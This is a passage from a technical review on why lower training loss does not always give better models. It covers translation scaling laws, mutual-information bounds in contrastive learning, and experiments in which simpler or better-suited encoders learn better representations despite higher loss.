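Anyone can calculate this score before training a model, though the choice of 0.8 for the target language and 0.7 for English may reflect the translation results, since target-language pretraining did better. The score doesn't predict when BLEU breaks from the law. English-only pretraining has a score of 0.7 for all three pairs, but BLEU broke from the law for only one of them. French and Romanian text have a score of 0 for English-to-German, and BLEU still followed the law.

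A shortage of translations doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers attribute the break to poor alignment combined with a relatively small fine-tuning set, but it occurred with two French sets and not with smaller German and Romanian sets. Something particular to the French data or test set may be involved.

For practical use, Isik and colleagues recommend a different test, based on BLEU itself. The developer fine-tunes checkpoints at intervals, records their BLEU scores and tries to fit the law, which needs at least three points. If the law fits, the developer can use it to forecast BLEU and stop pretraining if the forecast is too low. If BLEU goes up and down, the developer compares the best checkpoint with a model trained on the translations alone. Isik and colleagues treat a departure from the law at any point as evidence that the pretraining text is poorly aligned.

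This is sensible advice for deciding when to stop, but it makes the explanation circular. If a break in BLEU is used to show that the text is misaligned, misalignment cannot also explain the break. The real evidence of a problem is the drop in BLEU, because the quality of the fit is an unreliable signal. The reported prediction errors for the two broken French curves are 0.042 and 0.034, which fall within the range for the well-aligned texts (0.005 to 0.061). Unless the researchers left out the checkpoints after the break, the error alone would not have identified the problem cases.

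A better test would use a graded measure of how much text in each language a model was trained on. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for large language models, uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Across 29 target languages, the logarithm of that share had a correlation of 0.86 with the average translation score. Scores ranged from 0.29 for Fijian to 0.89 for Portuguese, and the source sentences were the same for every language. The measure doesn't depend on the translation results, but languages with little web text also tend to have few published translations, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. It also covers only quality, not loss, so it doesn't show whether the two diverge for the rarer languages.

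### Language models fine-tuned to translate

When the pretraining text covers both languages, loss and learned metrics mostly agree in larger models too. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on English with either German or Chinese. They then fine-tuned the models to translate from English, either by adjusting all the parameters or by freezing them and training a small number of new ones. Two methods train only new parameters: prompt tuning adds trainable vectors to the input, and LoRA adds small trainable matrices inside the network. The table gives the correlations between perplexity and BLEURT, where −1 means perfect agreement because lower perplexity is better.

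| Task and what varied | All parameters | Prompt tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, model size | −0.184 | −0.986 | −0.988 |
| German, pretraining data | −0.792 | −0.967 | −0.980 |
| Chinese, model size | −0.984 | −0.994 | −0.995 |
| Chinese, pretraining data | −0.994 | −0.979 | −0.978 |

More pretraining data therefore lowered perplexity and raised BLEURT, as Isik and colleagues' results for matched text would suggest. The effect on the loss was modest. For German with all parameters adjusted, the fitted exponents imply that doubling the pretraining data removes about 14% of the reducible loss, while doubling the model's size removes about 30%.

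The exception is the correlation of −0.184 for German model size, which is too weak to be statistically significant. Like the Google plateau, it involves larger models translating English into German, and the test sets come from the years after WMT had stopped using translated sources. But the Chinese test sets come from the same years and show no such problem. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so beam search is not the cause. They attribute some of the noise in their results to unstable training and overfitting to the development set, which may also explain this correlation.

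Perplexity and translation quality disagree more clearly in *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026), which fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter language models, one from the LLaMA family and one from Qwen, for languages with little training data. Perplexity on the reference translations was generally lower when translations were better, and training lowered it in every language and direction. However, in some translations out of English, the back-translation method produced better translations than a standard fine-tuning baseline despite a higher perplexity. With LLaMA, perplexity was 28.60 for back-translation and 18.37 for the baseline; with Qwen, it was 82.09 and 18.71. The differences are 0.44 and 1.48 nats per token, many times the improvement in loss in the Google plateau.

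A few reference tokens with very low probability could produce gaps of this size. If a model gives one reference token in twenty a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, its average loss rises by 0.46 nats. The translation need not change, because the model would not have chosen that token at either probability. A model trained on back-translated text might do this when the reference uses an unfamiliar spelling or name. Confirming this would require the losses for individual tokens.

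So a mismatch between loss and quality also occurs in fine-tuned language models, but *Back-Translation Still Matters* compares training methods, whereas Isik and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining within a single method. To test their explanation, researchers would need to repeat the English-only experiment with more target languages and several random samples of the fine-tuning data. If BLEU fluctuated only for French, the cause would probably be that dataset rather than the absence of the target language from pretraining.

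## Tighter mutual-information bounds and worse image representations

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga et al., 2019) showed that two encoders with the same contrastive loss on the same views of an image need not be about equally good, and that a tighter bound on mutual information can go with a worse representation. An earlier account of why a lower loss should give better representations therefore can't be the whole explanation. In that account, minimising the loss was supposed to maximise the mutual information between two views of an image, and an encoder that kept more of this information should be more useful for later tasks.

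### From the contrastive loss to mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent. Suppose a dataset contains eight equally common kinds of object, and two views of an image share only the kind of object. Seeing one view raises the probability of the correct kind of object for the other from 1/8 to 1, so the mutual information is ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If the views also share one of four equally common background colours, the mutual information rises to ln 32, or 3.47 nats. The background adds to the total even if no later task needs it.

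Ralph Linsker's InfoMax principle, proposed in 1988, holds that a good representation should preserve as much information as possible about its input. Van den Oord and colleagues applied a version of it to contrastive learning, arguing that an encoder which maximises the mutual information between its representations extracts the underlying variables that the inputs have in common. Encoding cannot create information, so the representations of two views share at most as much information as the views themselves.

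Nobody knows the true distribution of natural images, so researchers cannot calculate this quantity directly. They can, however, get a lower bound from the InfoNCE loss. Let $K$ be the number of candidates, this time including the true partner $y_1$. Like any cross-entropy, the loss is lowest when the model gives each candidate its true probability of being the partner. By Bayes' rule, that probability is $r(x,y_i)/\sum_j r(x,y_j)$, where $r(x,y) = p(y \mid x)/p(y)$. For a randomly drawn $y$, this ratio averages 1, so the negatives add about $K-1$ to the sum. The lowest possible loss is then approximately

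$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{r(x,y_1)}\right)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{K}{r(x,y_1)}\right] = \ln K - I(X;Y)$$

Rearranging gives $I(X;Y) \geq \ln K - L$. The bound still holds for a model with worse scores, because its higher loss only lowers the right-hand side. This derivation, from van den Oord and colleagues, relies on the approximation for the negatives. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved the bound without it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. For example, if a model has an average loss of 0.341 with four candidates, the views share at least $\ln 4 - 0.341 \approx 1.045$ nats.

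The bound cannot exceed $\ln K$, because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability and so cannot be negative. With a batch of 128, the ceiling is 4.85 nats. Even if two views shared 20 nats, a model that matched every pair perfectly would show only that they share at least 4.85. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that views of natural images probably do share more than the ceiling. The bound also falls short of the true value when the ceiling is at or above it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that when the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can give at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

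### Critics and encoders

The function that scores a pair is called the critic. Tschannen and colleagues compared three kinds, each of which takes the representations $x$ and $y$ of two views. A bilinear critic computes $x^\top W y$, where $W$ is a learned matrix. A separable critic passes each representation through its own small network and takes the dot product of the outputs. An MLP critic joins the two representations and feeds them into one small network, which can combine them in more complicated ways.

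The critic's capacity is distinct from the encoder's. The encoder produces the representation that researchers keep, while the critic is used only to calculate the loss during training. For a fixed encoder, a more flexible critic can only raise the best achievable bound, because it can get closer to the ideal scores. The boundary between encoder and critic depends partly on where researchers take the representation from. SimCLR, for example, discards its projection head after training, so the head is in effect part of the critic.

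Tschannen and colleagues trained with InfoNCE and also with a second bound, NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)] - e^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\left[e^{f(x,y)}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the critic. The first term rewards high scores for true pairs and the second penalises high scores for random ones. NWJ has no ceiling at $\ln K$, but its estimates are much noisier. For both bounds, the training loss is the negative of the bound, up to a constant, so a tighter bound means a lower loss.

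### Experiments on halves of digits

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The researchers cut each image into a top and a bottom half of 392 pixels each and treated the halves as two views. After training, a linear probe identified the digit from the representation of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half got about 85% right, and networks trained on the labels got about 94%. Unless stated otherwise, the critic was bilinear and the batch size was 128. All results are averages over 20 runs, measured on test images. The values of the bounds did not differ much between training and test images, so overfitting does not explain the results below.

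The first experiment used invertible encoders, so the input could always be recovered exactly from the representation, and the true mutual information was the same whatever the encoder's weights. Yet both the estimated bound and the probe accuracy rose during training. The improvement must have come from a change in the form of the information, not its amount.

The researchers then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make its representation as hard as possible for a linear classifier to use. A linear classifier learned to recognise digits from the representation while the encoder learned to make the classifier's predictions uniform. A new linear classifier trained on the result did worse than one trained on raw pixels, although the encoder still preserved all the information. Similarly, a compressed image file contains the whole picture, but a linear classifier would perform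 poorly on its bits. High mutual information therefore does not guarantee a good representation. The experiment does not establish that a low loss can accompany a bad representation, because the researchers trained this encoder without either bound, and a bilinear critic might have scored it poorly too.

The second experiment allowed the encoder to discard information. The researchers added the same random noise to both halves of each image, which made the noise shared information, and started the encoder close to a function that leaves its input unchanged. An encoder that maximised true mutual information would have kept the noise. Instead, as the bound and the accuracy rose, the encoder became steadily harder to invert numerically, apparently because it was suppressing much of the noise. It may not have lost any information in the strict mathematical sense.

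The third experiment is the clearest case of a lower loss with worse quality. It kept the encoders identical and changed only the critic. The bilinear critic had 10,000 weights and the other two had about 40,000 each. With NWJ, the MLP critic gave the tightest bound but the worst probe accuracy, barely above that of the raw pixels, while the bilinear critic gave the loosest bound and the best accuracy. A likely reason is that an MLP critic can match the halves even when the relevant information is hard to extract linearly. A bilinear critic is linear in each representation, so the encoder has to arrange the information in a form that a linear probe can also use.

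In the fourth experiment, the researchers held the bound's value fixed and changed the encoder. They trained an MLP with 238,000 parameters and a convolutional network with 220,000 to reach a bound of exactly 2 or 4 nats, instead of the highest value possible. For InfoNCE, these values correspond to losses of 2.85 and 0.85. The convolutional encoders had clearly better probe accuracy at both values and with both bounds. The two architectures were equally accurate when trained directly on labels, so the MLP could recognise the digits.

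### How much the experiments establish

The value of the bound alone does not explain the quality of a representation, but this does not make the bound useless. Within a single training run in the first two experiments, the bound rose together with accuracy, so a falling loss was a good sign. The bound failed, however, as a way to compare different critics or encoder architectures.

The evidence for the critic reversal is also thinner than the result may suggest. With InfoNCE, the loss used in most contrastive learning, all three critics came close to the maximum of 4.85 nats. The MLP critic still gave worse representations, but the bounds were too similar to rank the critics. Only NWJ showed a tighter bound with worse accuracy, and NWJ is the noisier of the two. The researchers tried batches of up to 512, which raise the ceiling to 6.24 nats, and report consistent results. Still, these are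 small grey images of half a digit, and a result about critics on MNIST need not carry over to large encoders trained on photographs. (Encoder capacity can cause reversals too, but that needs separate evidence.)

### The metric-learning account

Tschannen and colleagues suggest that metric learning explains the success of contrastive methods better. In metric learning, a network learns to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. The basic training example is a triplet: an anchor, a positive that should end up near it and a negative that should end up further away. The InfoNCE loss for a view $x$ with partner $y_1$ can be written as

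$$\ell = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j) - f(x,y_1)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the differences between the partner's score and the others. If one encoder handles both views and the critic is a dot product, the loss is the same as the multi-class K-pair loss, an existing metric-learning loss.

From this point of view, the most flexible critic available is best for estimating mutual information, but a simple one is better for learning representations with useful distances between them, as the third experiment suggests.

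The choice of negatives also matters more in metric learning. The InfoNCE bound holds only if the negatives are independent random draws, and Tschannen and colleagues show that otherwise $\ln K - L$ can exceed the true mutual information. Practitioners often benefit from breaking this condition. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments, taking negatives from the same speaker raised accuracy on speech sounds from 64.6% to 65.5%, plausibly because the encoder could no longer rule out negatives by voice and had to use the sounds themselves. The 0.9-point gain is small, however.

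The metric-learning account does not explain why convolutional encoders beat MLPs when the bound is the same. It is another interpretation of the same formula, so two encoders with equal loss are also equally good under this account.

### Choosing what the views share

Defenders of the information account responded by focusing on the views instead of the encoder. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue that the best views share all the information needed for the later task and as little else as possible, which they call the InfoMin principle. The encoder misses something the task needs if the views share too little, and the representation includes irrelevant detail if they share too much.

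They tested this by cutting two 64-by-64-pixel patches from the same photograph and varying the distance between them. As the patches moved apart, the InfoNCE estimate of their mutual information fell. Probe accuracy rose until the second patch was offset by 128 pixels in each direction, then fell.

A more revealing test used videos of a digit moving over a background photograph. The researchers controlled whether the two views shared the digit, its position or the background, then probed the representation for all three.

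| What the views shared | Digit error | Background error | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

With ten classes, guessing gives an error of 90%. The views in the last row shared the most information, but the representation was almost useless for recognising digits. Tian and colleagues suspect that the encoder used the background as a shortcut. Once the background alone identifies the right partner, the loss is near zero, and learning the digit would barely reduce it further. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) describe the same limit mathematically in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*. As the InfoNCE bound approaches $\ln K$, the gradient that drives learning vanishes.

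The principle also led to a stronger set of augmentations, with which a ResNet-50 reached 73.0% on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR on the same architecture. But the right amount of shared information depends on the task, which developers often don't know in advance. When Tian and colleagues trained a network to find colour channels with minimal mutual information, it usually removed too much information. On one colour scheme, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.3%, and it rose to 87.0% only when the network also learned from some labels.

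These results do not contradict Tschannen and colleagues, because losses on different views are not comparable, just as losses under different SimCLR augmentations were not. Tian and colleagues warn that the InfoNCE estimate depends on the architecture, and they kept the architecture fixed within each comparison.

Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, defend the information account more directly by showing that several contrastive methods maximise a bound on mutual information between views. They also explain that augmentation is essential because, without it, the loss only requires the images to have distinguishable vectors. Shuffling the vectors among the images then leaves the loss unchanged, even if it scatters dogs that had been grouped together. Augmentation breaks this symmetry when two images can produce the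 same view. In their tests, cropping gave most of the benefit, while flipping and conversion to grey did no better than no augmentation. However, some of their evidence counts against tighter bounds. They proved that restricting the negatives to images similar to the current one gives a looser bound than InfoNCE, yet these harder negatives produced better representations on several tasks.

### The information account since 2024

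Researchers still build on the mutual-information account. *Poly-View Contrastive Learning* (2024) extends it from two views to many, and *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses it to combine two kinds of contrastive method. But recent experiments support the conclusion that more mutual information, or a better estimate of it, is not enough to produce good representations.

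Ryu and colleagues tested whether estimating mutual information more accurately would improve the representations. In ordinary InfoNCE, multiplying the exponentiated scores of all the candidates for a view by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so the mutual information can't be recovered from the scores alone. They fixed the scale by adding one more possible answer, that none of the candidates is the partner. On benchmarks where the true value was known, the new method gave the most accurate estimates of those they compared. But when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, probe accuracy was 65.74% with the new method and 65.98% with ordinary InfoNCE. They conclude that the success of contrastive learning does not come from accurate estimation.

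Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, are more sympathetic to the information account. They derive a wide range of training methods, including some that use no negatives, from a single bound on mutual information. On CIFAR-10, one of their simplified methods had the highest estimated mutual information in its group of four, by three different estimators, but the lowest probe accuracy, at 88.6% compared with 91.3% for the best. The researchers point out that the estimators may be tighter for some methods than for others, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of true values. They conclude that maximising mutual information helps to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation, but does not by itself produce the best representations.

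Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, examine how well a representation serves each task instead of how much information it contains in total. They analyse an idealised training objective and prove that the best representation with $r$ dimensions keeps the $r$ features that are most stable from one view to another. A task survives to the extent that those features can predict its labels. If the augmentations change the colours in photographs of faces, for example, the representation might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour. This explains why the choice of views matters so much, without estimating mutual information. However, the analysis assumes an encoder that can represent any function, so it cannot explain why convolutional encoders did better than MLPs at the same bound.

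## Simpler contrastive models with higher loss and better representations

Tschannen and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder to the same loss and found that one gave better representations. Saunshi and colleagues instead trained each encoder to the lowest loss they could reach. On artificial data, photographs and news articles, they found cases where an encoder with a higher loss had the better representation, sometimes by a wide margin.

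These encoders were simple in different senses. The linear model and the model that averages word vectors have low capacity, meaning they can represent only a narrow range of functions. The convolutional network that did best on photographs has plenty of capacity, and its advantage probably comes from a design that suits images. Only the results for the linear and word-averaging models therefore support the claim that lower capacity helps.

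### A label that depends on 10 numbers out of 50

In the artificial data, each input is a list of 50 numbers, all of them either +1 or −1. These lists are the corners of a 50-dimensional cube, or hypercube. Only the first 10 numbers affect the label:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{10} x_{10})$$

where the researchers drew the weights $w_i$ at random. To make a view, they kept the first 10 numbers and multiplied the other 40 by a random factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is 0.3, for example, those 40 numbers become +0.3 or −0.3. This looks like an ideal augmentation, because it disturbs only the numbers that have no effect on the label.

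The researchers trained a linear encoder and a two-layer network with 100 hidden units and 20 outputs on 50,000 inputs, then measured probe accuracy on 12,500 others. Results for the trained encoders are averages over ten runs. For comparison, the table also includes two representations with the lowest possible loss, which they constructed rather than trained.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy |
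|---|---|---|
| Constructed, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss in the table and almost perfect accuracy. The two-layer network's loss is about halfway between the linear encoder's loss and the minimum, but a probe on its representation is wrong about a quarter of the time.

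Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, raised the network's accuracy by 15 points with no measurable change in loss. The researchers chose its strength from seven values by comparing probe accuracy, which requires labels, so a developer without labels might gain less. Still, two networks with the same architecture and loss can differ a lot in quality.

The two-layer network could have matched the linear encoder. If its hidden units are ReLUs, as is usual, it needs only 40 of them to copy any linear encoder with 20 outputs. A ReLU passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. So training led to a worse representation with a lower loss, even though a good one was available.

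### How a useless representation can have the lowest loss

Shrinking the numbers in an input does not change their signs, so replacing each number in a view with +1 or −1, according to its sign, recovers the whole input. Augmentations are called disjoint when, as here, each view can come from only one input. An encoder with enough capacity can therefore recover the input from any view and map each input to its own vector, and these vectors can be arranged in any way.

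A version with only two numbers shows why the arrangement matters. Let the first number be the label, and let the augmentation shrink the second. Suppose that an encoder recovers the input from each view and places it on a circle at one of four angles:

| Input | Label | Useful arrangement | Useless arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | 0° | 0° |
| (+1, −1) | +1 | 90° | 180° |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 180° | 270° |
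| (−1, +1) | −1 | 270° | 90° |

In both arrangements, all the views of an input map to one point, and each point has two others 90° away and one 180° away. The contrastive loss depends only on these angles, so it is the same for both. In the useful arrangement, a straight line through the centre separates the two labels. In the useless one, the two inputs labelled +1 are opposite each other, so any such line puts them on different sides and misclassifies one. The same is true of the two inputs labelled −1, so accuracy is 50%.

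A linear encoder can't produce the useless arrangement, because it always maps opposite inputs, such as (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), to opposite points. It can't undo the random shrinking either. If it ignores the second number, different inputs share a point, and if it uses that number, views of one input get mapped to different points. Either way, the loss stays above the minimum.

### Photographs

Saunshi and colleagues specify that they measured accuracy on held-out data for the hypercube, but do not specify this for the loss. They measured both on unseen images for photographs, which rules out overfitting there.

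They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using the SimCLR loss for up to 1,000 epochs (passes over the training images). ResNet-18 is a convolutional network. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers. Every five epochs they recorded the loss and the probe accuracy, and they stopped each curve where the test loss was lowest.

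With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, the three curves were very similar. A given loss corresponded to about the same accuracy in every architecture, so the loss was a reasonable guide to accuracy. The curves diverged when the researchers removed random cropping, with or without horizontal flipping.

The largest gap came from a hard-to-see change to the images. The researchers computed a 128-bit hash of each image, a string of bits that looks random but is always the same for the same image, and wrote it into 16 of the 1,024 pixels in every view of that image. These "hash pixels" make the augmentations disjoint because they are enough to identify the image. ViT and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but their probe accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. ResNet-18's accuracy was unaffected, although its loss stayed far above the minimum.

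ViT and MLP-Mixer must have learned a general way of comparing the 16 pixels in any two views. Memorisation can't explain their low loss, because the hash of an unseen image has no useful relation to the hashes of the training images. Comparing the pixels solves the matching task without any information about what the photograph shows.

### What ordinary augmentations reveal

Even without artificial hash pixels, an ordinary augmented view reveals a lot about which image it came from. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a view came from. On new views of the same images, the networks were right more than 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.02% for guessing. The sets of views that standard augmentations produce from different images are therefore close to disjoint, at least among 5,000 images.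 A much larger collection would contain more near-duplicates, so views of different images might overlap more often.

Theories that explain the success of contrastive learning by the loss alone have trouble accounting for this. For example, *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that the contrastive loss gives upper and lower bounds on the error on later tasks, provided that two views of an image are independent given its class. Views that can identify one dog among 5,000 dogs violate this assumption because they share much more than their class.

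The researchers also checked whether a bad representation can have a low loss under the full set of SimCLR augmentations, with which all three architectures had done well. They trained a ResNet and, at each step, subtracted the class average from each image's representation before computing the loss. This gives all classes about the same average, which makes them hard for a linear probe to separate. The resulting representation had a low contrastive loss but poor accuracy.

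This procedure needs the labels, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce the same result. But if a bad representation can have a low loss under these augmentations, a low loss can't fully explain why ordinary training works so well with them. Something about the architecture or the training method must also lead it to good representations.

### News articles

The text experiments used AG News, a collection of articles on four topics: world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Saunshi and colleagues compared three encoders, all trained from scratch with only the contrastive loss. The bag-of-words model learns one vector for each word and averages them, so it ignores word order. The GRU, a recurrent network, reads the words one at a time and updates an internal state. The third encoder was a small transformer with four layers. The researchers measured the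 contrastive loss on 10,000 held-out articles.

They tried four ways of making a view:

- dropping a random 30% of the words
- dropping 30% of the words and shuffling the rest
- keeping either the first or the second half of the article
- keeping the first half, the second half or the whole article

The bag-of-words model had the best probe accuracy under all four augmentations, at about 90%, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss. When the augmentation only dropped words, the GRU also did well, but the transformer failed to classify the topics despite reaching a very low loss. Shuffling the remaining words improved the transformer's accuracy, but it stayed below that of the bag-of-words model. When the augmentation used half-articles, both the GRU and the transformer failed.

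The bag-of-words model has low capacity because it can only average word vectors, not because it has few parameters. With 11,970 words and 128 numbers for each, it has about 1.5 million parameters, which is not tiny next to a four-layer transformer of this size.

The researchers also trained versions of the encoders that output only two numbers, and plotted the results for the word-dropping augmentation. The transformer placed the views of each article almost exactly together, which lowers the loss, but it spread articles on all four topics over the same places. The GRU's representations were also hard to separate by topic. The bag-of-words model brought views of the same article together only roughly, but the topics tended to occupy different quarters of the plot. The transformer's pattern is much like the useless arrangement on the circle, where every input has a consistent position that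 doesn't help predict its label.

With half-articles, the GRU had failed with 128 outputs, but it did almost as well as bag-of-words when the output was restricted to two numbers. This fits the idea that a tighter limit on the encoder can help, though bag-of-words dropped from about 90% to about 80% with so few outputs.

The most surprising result was that the GRU and the transformer, which had both failed with halves alone, did well when the whole article was added to the two halves as a possible view. Theories based on overlap predict the opposite, since a whole article is easier to identify than half of one, and adding it makes overlap between different articles less likely. Encoders trained only on halves had never seen whole articles, which the probe uses, but this mismatch did not cause their failure, since they still failed when the researchers tested them on averages over augmented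 views instead.

Adding the whole article also changes how much text the two views share. If the researchers drew the views independently and with equal chances, they share no text half the time when only halves are available, but only two times in nine when the whole article is available too. More shared text might encourage an encoder to represent which words are present, as bag-of-words does. But this can't be the full explanation, because the transformer also failed when the augmentation dropped 30% of the words, which leaves each view with an average of 70% of the words in the other.

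These results come from small models and one dataset, and the researchers used a higher learning rate for the bag-of-words model than for the other two. In this setting, a low contrastive loss was not enough for a transformer to learn topics. The results provide little evidence about large transformers with other kinds of pretraining.

### Shortcuts within a single architecture

Hash pixels are an extreme example of a shortcut, a feature that lets the encoder solve the matching task without learning the features that downstream tasks need. Shortcuts can make lower loss go with worse representations even when the encoder's architecture stays the same.

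Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained 33 ResNet-18 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss tended to have better probe accuracy for colour but worse accuracy for shape and texture. They also trained seven encoders on photographs with copies of a handwritten digit pasted over them. Encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise the digit better and the object in the photograph worse.

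These encoders differed in their training settings, mainly the temperature and how similar the negatives were to the current image. The researchers computed all the losses at a temperature of 0.5 to make them more comparable, but this still favours an encoder trained at 0.5 over one trained at 0.05. Higher temperatures also led encoders to favour colour over shape and texture, so temperature may account for much of the correlation. The researchers also prove that, in an idealised version of the task, an encoder can reach the minimum loss while discarding any given feature.

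In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) made the competition between features easier to control by placing two handwritten digits on a blank canvas. They kept one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table gives the probe accuracy for the small digit with a ResNet-18.

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Trained on labels |
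|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 40 | 98.3% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 60 | 24.9% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| 80 | 20.3% | 39.9% | 99.0% |

A probe on an untrained network gets about 16.5% on the small digit, so contrastive training at a temperature of 0.2 taught the encoder almost nothing about that digit. Accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. The network trained on labels recognised both digits, which rules out a lack of capacity as the cause. The large digit probably served as a shortcut, like the shared backgrounds in Tian and colleagues' videos.

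The same researchers also added channels to CIFAR-10 images, alongside the usual red, green and blue. They gave each image a random number, written in binary with one channel per bit, and both views of an image carried the same number. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the ResNet-18's representation so much worse that it seemed not to depend on the photograph at all. Fifteen bits can distinguish 32,768 images, which is plenty for matching views within a batch.

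This seems to conflict with the hash-pixel experiment, where 128 bits of identifying information left a ResNet-18 unaffected. The difference is probably due to where the bits were placed. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and then averages the results over the image, so it has difficulty reading particular values from 16 particular pixels. ViT and MLP-Mixer can do this more easily because they have parameters tied to position. In Chen, Luo and Li's images, each bit filled a whole channel, and averaging over positions preserves such a signal. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, ResNet-18 is protected only against shortcuts that its design makes hard to use.

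### Low capacity or a suitable architecture

The hypercube and news article experiments are the best evidence that lower capacity can help. The two-layer network can compute every function the linear encoder can (assuming ReLUs), and a transformer can come close to averaging word vectors by attending equally to every word. In both cases, the more flexible encoder could have produced something like the better representation, but it learned a worse representation with a lower loss.

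In the CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, nothing suggests that ResNet-18 can generally represent fewer functions than ViT or MLP-Mixer. It identified individual images among 5,000 with near-perfect accuracy, so it had enough capacity to encode an image's identity, but it lacked an easy way to do so from the hash pixels. Researchers call a model's built-in preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias.

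An experiment in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of simplicity. The researchers drew points from the surface of an ordinary sphere, transformed them in several ways, and trained encoders to match pairs of nearby points. The two points in a pair always had the same first coordinate, much as two views of a photograph share some properties. One encoder was a general-purpose network with five hidden layers, and the other had a structure designed to reverse each transformation. The researchers measured quality by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the original coordinates that a linear fit from the representation explains.

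| Transformation | Loss, general network | $R^2$, general network | Loss, matched encoder | $R^2$, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.71 | 0.06 | 6.06 | 0.99 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 5.71 | 0.05 | 6.04 | 0.99 |
| Separate rotations of slices | 5.85 | 0.25 | 6.22 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 5.95 | 0.72 | 6.08 | 1.00 |

In every row, the general network has the lower loss and the worse representation. Its scores for the first two transformations are only 0.05 or 0.06. Because the three coordinates vary equally, an encoder that kept only the shared one in a linear form would have an $R^2$ of about 0.33. A linear fit could therefore recover almost none of even the shared coordinate from the general network's representation, although the task of matching pairs depended on it.

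For the linear map, the matched encoder is a single linear layer whose output is scaled to unit length, so this row resembles the hypercube result and supports the claim about capacity. The encoders for the sliced and twisted spheres contain small neural networks along with the right kind of rotation, so their success is better evidence for the value of a suitable design than for the claim about capacity. The general network did well when the pairs varied in all three coordinates, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 for every transformation, so its poor results depended on combining a flexible encoder with restricted pairs.

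Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained three encoders on CIFAR-10, each with about 11 million parameters. ResNet-18 had the best probe accuracy, followed by a ViT and then an ordinary fully connected network, which treats the image as one long list of pixel values. The order was the same under all three sets of augmentations, and the gap was wider without cropping. This agrees with the earlier finding that architecture matters more when augmentations are weak, and the similar parameter counts rule out size as the cause. However, the comparison doesn't include loss, so it doesn't show whether choosing an encoder by its loss would have led to the wrong choice.

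A direct test of capacity on photographs would vary only the size of a single architecture, for example by training narrow and wide ViTs on images with hash pixels. If the narrow ones had a higher loss and better probe accuracy, that would extend the hypercube result to real images. Saunshi and colleagues trained each architecture at only one size, so their CIFAR-10 curves can't separate the effect of capacity from that of design.

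## Why limited capacity can help, and when larger models still win

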